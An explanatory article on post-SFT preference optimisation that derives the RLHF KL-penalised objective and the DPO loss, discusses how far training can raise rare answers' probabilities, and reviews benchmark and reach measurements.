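# Preference Optimisation After Supervised Fine-Tuning: DPO, SimPO and Online Methods

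## The two training stages and what each one learns from

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected, and training adjusts the model to favour the chosen answers. Developers normally apply it after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token (a word or a piece of one) in example answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023. SimPO is a later, simpler variant of DPO, and online methods sample new answers from the model during training.

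Both stages build on a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet might. After SFT, the model replies that the capital is Paris. Preference optimisation therefore starts from a model that already answers questions, and it changes how likely each possible answer is.

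### Answer probabilities and the SFT loss

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. That probability is a product with one factor per token, and each factor depends on the prompt and on the tokens so far:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.36. Long answers have tiny probabilities even when each token is likely. For example, a hundred tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

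SFT minimises the negative of that sum, averaged over a set of example answers:

L_SFT = − [ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + … ]

For the three-token answer, the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02, and it would reach zero only if the model gave that answer every time. As Lambert points out, pretraining uses the same loss. In fine-tuning, however, developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions.

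At each position in an SFT example, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient step on the SFT loss raises the score of the token in the example and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The loss has no term for how bad each alternative is, so it lowers the scores of a good synonym and a factual error by the same amount if they are equally probable.

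### One prompt, two kinds of data

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One answer explains the colour by Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other puts it down to how light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff", and concludes that it is basically just physics.

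As an SFT example, the scattering answer supplies a target at every position, so after "due to", the next word should be "Rayleigh". The vague answer isn't used. As a preference pair, the two answers come with a single bit of information, which is that an annotator picked the one about scattering. The chosen answer names a mechanism, has a more formal tone and is four words longer, and any of these could have been the reason, which nobody recorded. Over thousands of pairs the irrelevant differences should average out, but only if they aren't correlated with the annotators' choices. If annotators tend to pick longer answers, for example, the model will learn to write longer answers.

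A preference pair includes a response to avoid, which an SFT example lacks. Lambert writes that SFT updates the model per token towards a specific text, while preference training works on whole responses and includes negative feedback. A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good, since one of two poor answers is still marked as chosen. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, observes that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, many people can tell which of two explanations is better without being able to write the better one.

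### From comparisons to a reward

To train on such choices, researchers need a formula that connects them to a number the model can optimise. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score, the reward r, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

p(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

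The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. If the scattering answer has reward 2 and the vague one reward 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that annotators will choose the scattering answer 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so the reward scale has no fixed zero.

A probabilistic model suits the data because annotators disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the labelers who compared answers to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. But the formula gives each answer only one score, so it can't distinguish a population split evenly between people who prefer terse answers and people who prefer long ones from a population with no preference.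 In the lecture, Lambert calls the model a useful approximation and not a law of nature, which seems about right. DPO and SimPO both use this model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO was designed to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Earlier researchers had used RLHF to summarise text and imitate styles, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general instructions, using a three-stage process that became standard.

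They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired labelers. Next, they had labelers rank four to nine sampled answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the labelers' choice. Finally, they had the SFT model answer about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, scored the answers with the reward model, and used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to make high-scoring answers more likely.

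That last stage does not maximise the reward alone. Its objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation E runs over prompts and over answers sampled from the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one takes the log of the ratio between new and old probability for each answer and averages these logs, weighting each answer by its new probability:

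KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. Let A have reward 1 and B reward 0, and set β (beta), the weight of the divergence penalty, to 0.5. The unchanged policy scores 0.50 on the full objective. A policy that always gives A gets the highest reward, but a penalty of 0.35 reduces its score to 0.65. The best policy gives A about 88% of the time and scores 0.72. With β at 0.1, the best policy almost always gives A.

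The divergence depends on the starting probability as well as the size of the change. If the reference policy had given A a probability of 0.001, raising it to 0.5 would produce a divergence of about 2.8, more than seven times that of going from 0.5 to 0.9. If the reference probability were zero, giving the answer any probability would make the penalty infinite.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is only a proxy for human judgement. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labelers whose data was not used in training 69.6% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety in the answers, which could otherwise collapse to a single high-scoring one. Without the penalty, training is prone to over-optimisation, in which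 the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

The recipe became famous because labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of an SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. This large gap does not show that training on comparisons works better than training on examples, because the InstructGPT model had also benefited from human judgements on 33,000 prompts that were not in the SFT model's training data. Training the SFT model on more data of any kind might have narrowed the gap.

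The recipe was also hard to run. It requires several large models, and the policy must repeatedly generate answers during training, which is slow and expensive. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert recalls that in spring 2023 many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most models advertised as "aligned" had only been through SFT. DPO removed both the separate reward model and the sampling loop by computing its loss directly from stored preference pairs. People did not find data and settings that made it work well until about autumn of that year.

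### How researchers score the results

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so most papers on DPO and SimPO report win rates, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed baseline model's. The judge is nearly always another language model, and most of the reported win rates come from two benchmarks.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. Longer answers can easily inflate this figure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that the baseline model's own win rate, 50% by construction, fell to 22.9% when they prompted it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. They corrected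 for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero estimates the win rate at equal lengths. Under the same prompts, this length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, was 0.98, up from 0.94 for the raw win rate.

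Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters could shift this win rate from 23% to 29% by following different length instructions. Many papers report gains of a few points between two training methods, which fall within that range.

Arena-Hard uses fewer, harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 of 200,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, keeping those a model had rated as specific, complex and technically demanding. The judge model compares each answer twice with one from an early version of GPT-4, with the order swapped the second time, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into scores. Style also affects these scores. Telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer in more detail raised its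 score from 44.5 to 53.5, but the advantage vanished once the researchers controlled for length and formatting. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo as judge ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher, and Anthropic's lower, than human voters did.

A win rate measures how often one judge model prefers a model's answers to those of one baseline, and both baselines are now several generations old. Win rates are most useful for comparing methods that start from the same model. Even then, a test that measures preference somewhat favours methods trained on preferences, and a higher win rate need not mean more correct answers.

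### Two questions about the second stage

Preference optimisation may only redistribute probability among answers the model could already produce. Lambert describes a broader version of this idea, the elicitation view, which holds that all training after the base model draws out abilities that are already there. *LIMA* proposes a stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that such training mostly teaches the model which style and format to use. Lambert rejects this hypothesis as stated, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests, and expects the elicitation view to hold only for training that is light compared with what leading laboratories now do. Preference optimisation with DPO is fairly light, and the KL penalty in the objective discourages large increases in the probability of rare answers,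 so redistribution is a reasonable first guess. Testing it requires first defining how rare an answer can be and still count as one the model could produce.

Lambert reads the later literature as showing that preference training kept proving hard to replace with SFT alone. After ChatGPT appeared, many developers had believed that fine-tuning on good examples was enough, and a number of papers reported approximating RLHF that way. Most comparisons of the two stages resemble InstructGPT's, where the second stage adds new data as well as a new loss. A cleaner test starts with one SFT model and one set of preference pairs, then fine-tunes one copy of the model on only the chosen answers and trains another on the full pairs. Any difference between the copies then comes from the rejected answers and the loss that uses them.

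## What it means for an answer to be within reach

If preference optimisation only redistributes probability among answers a model could already produce, there must be a limit to how far it can raise the probability of a rare one. The KL-penalised objective used in RLHF has an exact solution that implies such a limit. DPO is derived from the same solution.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

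For a single prompt, the objective is the average of r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] over the answers y that the policy produces. Rafailov and colleagues solve it by moving the reward inside the logarithm:

objective = −β · E[ log ( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ) ]

The bottom of the fraction is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), which is larger for answers with higher rewards. These products don't usually add up to one, but dividing each of them by their sum, Z, gives a probability distribution:

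π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The objective then becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference policy, the rewards and β. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0 and β at 0.5, the products are 3.69 and 0.5, so the better answer has a probability of 3.69 / (3.69 + 0.5), or 88%.

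*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls it the "reward-tilted reference" and notes that it stays inside the reference policy's support, the set of answers to which that policy gives a probability above zero. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy therefore also has zero probability under the tilted policy, however high its reward.

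For other answers, growth has a ceiling. Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers, so it can't be smaller than the value for the lowest reward. It follows that

π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp( (r_max − r_min) / β )

No answer's probability can grow by more than this factor, and by the same reasoning none can shrink by more than it.

### How far a rare answer can rise

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt: a poor one it gives often, a decent one it gives less often, and a good one it gives rarely.

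| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Decent | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 1.69, gives the probabilities in the table. The good answer becomes 12 times as likely, where the maximum possible increase is a factor of e³, or about 20. Halving β squares this maximum to about 403, and the good answer becomes 59 times as likely.

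If the good answer instead starts with a probability of one in a billion, and the decent one with 0.30, the good answer's probability rises to about one in 75 million when β is 1 and one in 7 million when β is 0.5. Both are still too small for anyone sampling from the model to notice the change.

These are fairly strong penalties, though. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation but 0.1 by default. At 0.1, the ceiling is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, and the one-in-a-billion answer would end up with 62% of the probability. In general, a rare answer becomes as likely as a common one when its reward advantage equals β times the log of the ratio of their starting probabilities. For a ratio of a billion, the required advantage is 20.7 at β = 1 but only 2.1 at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 2.1 means that annotators choose the rare answer 89% of the time, a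 clear but not extraordinary preference.

So the formula supports the redistribution view less than it first seems to. At a common setting of β, the best policy may give most of its probability to an answer that the SFT model would almost never produce. The practical obstacle is finding that answer. A million samples from the SFT model would have about a 0.1% chance of including it, so annotators would probably never see it.

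"Answer" here has to mean a group of answers rather than an exact string, since every particular long answer is rare. The formula also works for groups of answers with equal rewards, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. For example, explanations of the blue sky that mention Rayleigh scattering can be common as a group even though each wording is rare.

### How common answers disappear

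The exact solution never reduces a positive probability to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL-penalised policy therefore can't collapse onto a few outputs, provided that the reference policy gives every output some probability. This is true only in the sense that no probability reaches exactly zero, because an output can still become so unlikely that users will almost never see it. In the three-answer example, with the original starting probabilities and β at 0.1, the poor answer falls from 70% to about seven in a trillion.

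Training is meant to remove poor answers, but it can remove decent ones too. If two equally common answers have rewards that differ by 1, 27% of annotators prefer the lower-scoring one, yet at β = 0.1 the best policy gives that answer only about once in 22,000 samples. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty jointly determine the target. If that target is concentrated on a few answers, better optimisation won't restore the variety.

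The penalty is also much smaller for dropping a rare answer than for making one common. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it penalises a policy for producing answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not for missing valid answers that the reference policy would have given. In the example, dropping the good answer and leaving the other two in proportion adds a divergence of only 0.01, while raising its probability from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 1.6.

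### Effective support

A language model gives nearly every possible text at least a tiny probability, so researchers need a stricter definition of "within reach" than a probability above zero. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (April 2026), proposes one called effective support. The survey treats writing as a series of decisions, where the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and the action a is the next token. In the blue-sky example, one state is the prompt plus an answer written as far as "due to", and one possible action there is "Rayleigh".

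For a given set of prompts, the occupancy d(s, a) is the share of the model's decisions in which it reaches state s and takes action a, with each sampled answer carrying equal weight. Effective support contains the pairs whose occupancy is at least some threshold ε:

E_ε(π) = { (s, a) : d(s, a) ≥ ε }

The survey's main terms come from comparing this set before and after training. Expansion occurs when pairs below the threshold rise above it, and attrition occurs when pairs in the set drop out. Training mainly reshapes a policy when most of its effect comes from moving probability among pairs that are in the set both before and after.

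According to Zhao and colleagues, preference optimisation on a fixed dataset is usually reshaping, because the chosen and rejected answers normally come from behaviour the model can already produce, and training changes their relative probabilities. They expect the same when the pairs come from the current model, since it still has to generate the better answer. In their scheme, SFT expands support if its examples contain reasoning the model would rarely produce, and reshapes if they mostly adjust style or format.

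The survey also calls preference optimisation "not redundant with SFT", because SFT first makes useful answers available and preference optimisation then improves the ranking among them. This later stage can help even if it only reshapes the probabilities of answers the model can already give. If a model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 70% of the time, for example, preference optimisation can make the good answer more likely. But the survey doesn't measure how much a further round of SFT would have achieved instead, so "not redundant" describes the different roles of the two stages and isn't an experimental result.

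The survey makes an exception for chosen answers from a much stronger model, which can expose the trained model to solutions it would not otherwise reach. This exception could apply widely, because developers often reuse public datasets containing other models' answers. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise developers to first fine-tune their own model on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference policy. This raises the probability of those answers before DPO begins, so any expansion in what the model can reach would happen during SFT, even though the data came from preference pairs.

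Zhao and colleagues add that one method can expand, reshape and cause attrition at once, and that its main role depends on the task and the starting model. They present the framework as a way to compare methods rather than a standard measure of them.

### Where the definition is fragile

A model might answer a maths question in one of two ways. 99% of the time, it states a result immediately and is right in 10% of those cases. The other 1% of the time, it begins "Let's work through this" and is right in 80% of those cases. If training raises the probability of the second approach to 50% without changing the accuracy of either, overall accuracy rises from about 11% to 45%.

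Whether training expanded the set of answers within the model's reach depends on the threshold. Careful, correct answers had a total probability of 0.8% before training and 40% afterwards. If the threshold for that total is 1%, training brought a new kind of answer into reach, but if it is 0.1%, training only shifted probability among answers that were already within reach. The framework gives no reason to prefer either threshold.

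The example also shows how a change to early tokens makes later ones easier to reach. Every state after "Let's work through this" becomes 50 times as common, although the model makes the same choices in those states as before. Zhao and colleagues give this effect as one reason for defining support over state-action pairs rather than states alone. Small changes spread across an answer have a similar effect. Raising the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.95 makes a 100-token answer about 220 times as likely.

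Another difficulty with occupancy is that it shrinks as the number of prompts and the length of answers grow. With 1,000 equally common prompts and 100-token answers, a first token with probability 0.9 has an occupancy of nine in a million. If every token has that probability, the fiftieth has an occupancy of about five in 100 million. A threshold between the two figures would count the answer's opening as reachable and its middle as unreachable, even though the model gives each token the same probability. Fair comparisons therefore need the same prompts and answers of similar length, but preference training often changes length.

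### Trained networks and the exact optimum

The ceiling on growth holds for a policy that can represent any distribution and that training has fully optimised. A neural network can't set each answer's probability separately, because the same parameters produce all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for others. At β = 0.02, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but their average distance from the ideal distribution was 0.70, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The same family of toy models contained policies at a distance of 0.36, but the penalised objective led away from them and towards a narrow set of valid outputs.

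*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO has unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, but the policy has too few parameters to represent the target. DPO can then move the policy in the intended direction, in the opposite direction or not at all, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO still has a single best policy for each way of sampling the pairs, but that policy generally has no closed form.

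Finite data weakens the ceiling further. In many datasets, each pair has just one label. The reward difference that best fits a single label is infinite, because it makes the observed choice certain, and with an infinite difference there is no ceiling. The pairs also don't determine the probabilities of other answers. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example where the DPO loss is zero while 80% of the probability is on an answer outside the pair. In practice, early stopping and small learning rates probably limit the change as much as β does. According to Lambert, some recent reinforcement learning recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty towards a reference policy. The formula doesn't constrain those recipes.

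### Measuring reach before and after training

The theory doesn't determine the size of each effect, so researchers have to measure how much training expands or shrinks what a model can do. They usually do this by sampling many answers to questions with checkable solutions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct. It then compares the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, and counts how many the model gains and loses.

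Wu and colleagues' main model is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with an unusually long run of reinforcement learning. They tested it on 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, coding, logic and factual knowledge, making 1,024 to 16,384 attempts at each. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved 2,388. The six models they tested with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters still solved 93% to 99% of the questions that their starting models had solved. Questions that the starting models had not solved made up at most 2% of their successes.

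These small changes in reach came with large gains in reliability. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL's success rate was 28% on a single attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but within 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40% for the starting model.

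Whether a question counts as within reach depends on how many attempts the researchers make. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. After 8,192 failures, the limit is about 0.04%. Some gains and losses are therefore luck. But if training had changed nothing, luck would produce about equal numbers of each, and 175 against 48 is far from equal.

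Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. Answers to AIME, one of the mathematics competitions in the test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would be right about eight times in 8,192 attempts. The starting model may have got some of the lost questions right only by guessing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that checking final answers can let faulty reasoning through. They also measured the probability each model assigned to solutions written by two stronger models, a measure that doesn't depend on guessing. For AIME questions from 2024 that ProRL had lost, the average probability per token of one set of solutions fell from about 0.59 to 0.47. For questions it had gained in another competition set, the probability rose. This suggests that at least part of the loss is real.

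Reinforcement learning may reduce reach because it learns from the model's own attempts, whereas SFT can use solutions from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, one with SFT and the other with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With 256 attempts per question, the three largest benchmarks gave these results:

| Benchmark | Questions | SFT gained / lost | DAPO gained / lost |
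|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 272 | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| Olympiad | 675 | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

DAPO still did better on Minerva with a single attempt, 41% to 36%. The comparison fits Zhao and colleagues' view that outside examples are the more natural source of expansion. It doesn't test preference optimisation, which can learn from outside answers, as SFT does, but also learns from answers to avoid.

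Reach also depends on the prompt. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) added short strategy hints, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry, to mathematics problems during reinforcement learning. The hints widened the range of problems a 1.7-billion-parameter model could solve, and training it to reproduce the resulting correct solutions without hints raised its accuracy by 5% relative to DAPO. A 4-billion-parameter model solved no new problems with the hints and did not improve when trained with them. A solution that is nearly absent under one prompt may therefore be common under another, so changing the prompt during training may expand reach without a stronger model. This study, too, covers only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

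The measurements in *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) do include preference training. The researchers trained three models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, to solve problems by writing small logic programs and running them through an automatic solver. SFT used a teacher model's successful attempts. DPO then used pairs in which the chosen attempt had succeeded and was well supported by the solver's output, while the rejected one had failed or had weaker support. They tested each model on 7,254 problems, with four attempts at each.

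With the smallest model, the DPO version solved 25 problems that the SFT version didn't, and the SFT version solved 8 that the DPO version didn't. The corresponding counts were 13 and 8 for the middle model, and 7 and 0 for the largest. The split of 13 to 8 could easily be chance. Both versions of the smallest model solved 7,213 other problems, so DPO had very little room to extend what the model could solve. Four attempts are also too few to show that a problem was out of reach, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will fail all four attempts 24% of the time.

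The same study avoids the ceiling with a harder test of 1,000 problems from five difficult benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 71.5% of them at least once after SFT and 71.8% after DPO, a difference of about three problems. The share it solved on all four attempts rose from 40.9% to 43.9%. Reshaping should produce this pattern of more consistent success on roughly the same number of problems. But the gain in consistency did not require preference pairs in this test. When Ganguly and colleagues replaced DPO with further SFT using the same amount of computation, the model solved 44.0% of the problems on all four attempts and 70.0% at least once.

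Most preference training concerns open-ended requests, where no solver can mark an answer as correct. Measuring whether an answer is within reach would then require a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. It would also require a judge accurate enough that, over thousands of samples, its rare mistakes aren't confused with rare successes.

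## How DPO turns comparisons into a training loss

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty takes a reward and gives a policy. DPO treats the policy being trained as the best one for some reward, solves the formula for that reward, and trains the policy so that the reward predicts annotators' choices.

### Deriving the loss

For a single prompt, the best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

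Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log π\*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log [ π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z

An answer's reward is therefore β times the log of how much more likely the answer is under the best policy than under the reference model, plus a constant, β log Z. Nobody can compute that constant, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

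The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, however. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. Writing y_c for the chosen answer and y_r for the rejected one,

p(y_c beats y_r) = σ( β log [ π\*(y_c) / π_ref(y_c) ] − β log [ π\*(y_r) / π_ref(y_r) ] )

The last step replaces the unknown best policy π\* with the policy in training, π, and takes the negative log of the probability of the annotator's choice:

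L_DPO = − log σ( β log [ π(y_c) / π_ref(y_c) ] − β log [ π(y_r) / π_ref(y_r) ] )

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), but the reward is now β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)], known as the implicit reward. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

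Dropping β log Z loses nothing important, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same best policy. If the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, the implicit reward can match any reward function up to such an amount. β log Z also cancels in rankings of more than two answers.

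### The training procedure

DPO training has four steps:

1. Collect preference pairs. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and an annotator chooses one.
2. Make two copies of the SFT model. One is the policy to train, and the other stays frozen as the reference.
3. For each pair, compute four log-probabilities: the policy's and the reference's, each for the chosen and the rejected answer.
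4. Compute the loss and update the policy's parameters, then repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next batch.

In his lecture, Lambert implements the DPO loss in four lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues trained with batches of 64 pairs and gradually raised the learning rate to 1e-6 over the first 150 steps.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that DPO also saves memory because it needs no reward model. Nor does it need the value model that PPO normally uses to estimate how well an unfinished answer will score. The reference model's log-probabilities never change, so developers can also compute them once in advance and then unload the model.

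Suppose a pair consists of two answers of 100 tokens each, and β is 0.1. Before training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. The margin, which is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, is also zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the numbers might be these:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability | −60 | −50 |
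| Policy log-probability | −55 | −65 |
| Log-ratio | +5 | −15 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The margin is now 2 and the loss is 0.127. The chosen answer has become about 150 times as likely and the rejected one about 3 million times less likely. These large changes are the product of small changes to each token's probability. On average, each token in the chosen answer has become about 5% more likely and each token in the rejected one about 14% less likely.

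### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L_DPO = −β · w · [ ∇ log π(y_c) − ∇ log π(y_r) ]

where w = σ( implicit reward of y_r − implicit reward of y_c )

The first term in the brackets is an SFT step on the chosen answer. The second is an SFT step on the rejected answer with the sign reversed, which lowers its probability. The weight w multiplies both terms and is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer is the better one.

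Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. In the example, the weight falls to 0.12, about a quarter of its initial value, once the margin reaches 2. If training on other pairs had instead pushed the margin to −2, the weight would be 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly.

Without the weight, nothing would stop the updates, because a log-probability has no lower limit and the model can always reduce the loss further by making a rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method, called unlikelihood training, to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. For one post about a relationship, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

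### Choosing beta

In DPO, β determines how far the policy must move from the reference to reach a given margin between the preferred and rejected responses. For a margin of 2, the two responses' log-ratios must differ by 20 when β is 0.1, but only by 4 when β is 0.5. A larger β therefore leaves the policy closer to the reference.

If many annotators judged the same pair and 73% of them picked one answer, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 1, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The log-ratios would then differ by 10 at β = 0.1 and by 2 at β = 0.5. With a single label per pair, no finite margin minimises the loss.

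Lambert warns that a small β lets the policy over-optimise. He adds that the dataset and β together determine how far the optimal DPO solution is from the reference model. In online reinforcement learning, developers can instead measure this divergence on fresh samples and adjust the penalty during training.

### Choosing the reference

The reference should be the model that wrote the answers in the pairs, or one close to it. If another model wrote them, the KL penalty keeps the policy near answers that nobody judged. The answers in the pairs may also be unlike what the policy normally writes, so changing their probabilities may barely affect its behaviour.

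When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune on the chosen answers before running DPO. They had to do this for a set of 170,000 dialogues published by Anthropic. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, and used the result both as the reference and as the starting point for DPO.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a mismatch between the fine-tuned model and the preference data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on general instructions and then applied DPO to pairs from SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe and unsafe answers. The share of safe answers rose only from 41.6% to 55.4%. When they first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, DPO reached 71.8%, and the answers were also more helpful. Examples of safe answers would probably have made the model safer even without DPO, so the better match may explain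 only part of the gain. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised the share to 80.8%. PPO reached 99.5% starting from the model fine-tuned only on general instructions.

A reference can also be a poor starting point because it strongly favours the rejected answers. The best policy favours the chosen answer only if that answer's reward advantage exceeds β times the log of the ratio of the rejected answer's probability to the chosen answer's under the reference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this condition to preference pairs in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. With a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy still favours the rejected answer if the reference makes it more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the chosen one. At β = 0.5, a factor of just over 7 is enough.

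The loss does not show this. Suppose that in the example pair the reference log-probability of the chosen answer had been −80 instead of −60. With the same log-ratios, the policy's log-probabilities would be −75 for the chosen answer and −65 for the rejected one. The rejected answer would still be 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one, yet the loss would be 0.127 and the weight 0.12, as before.

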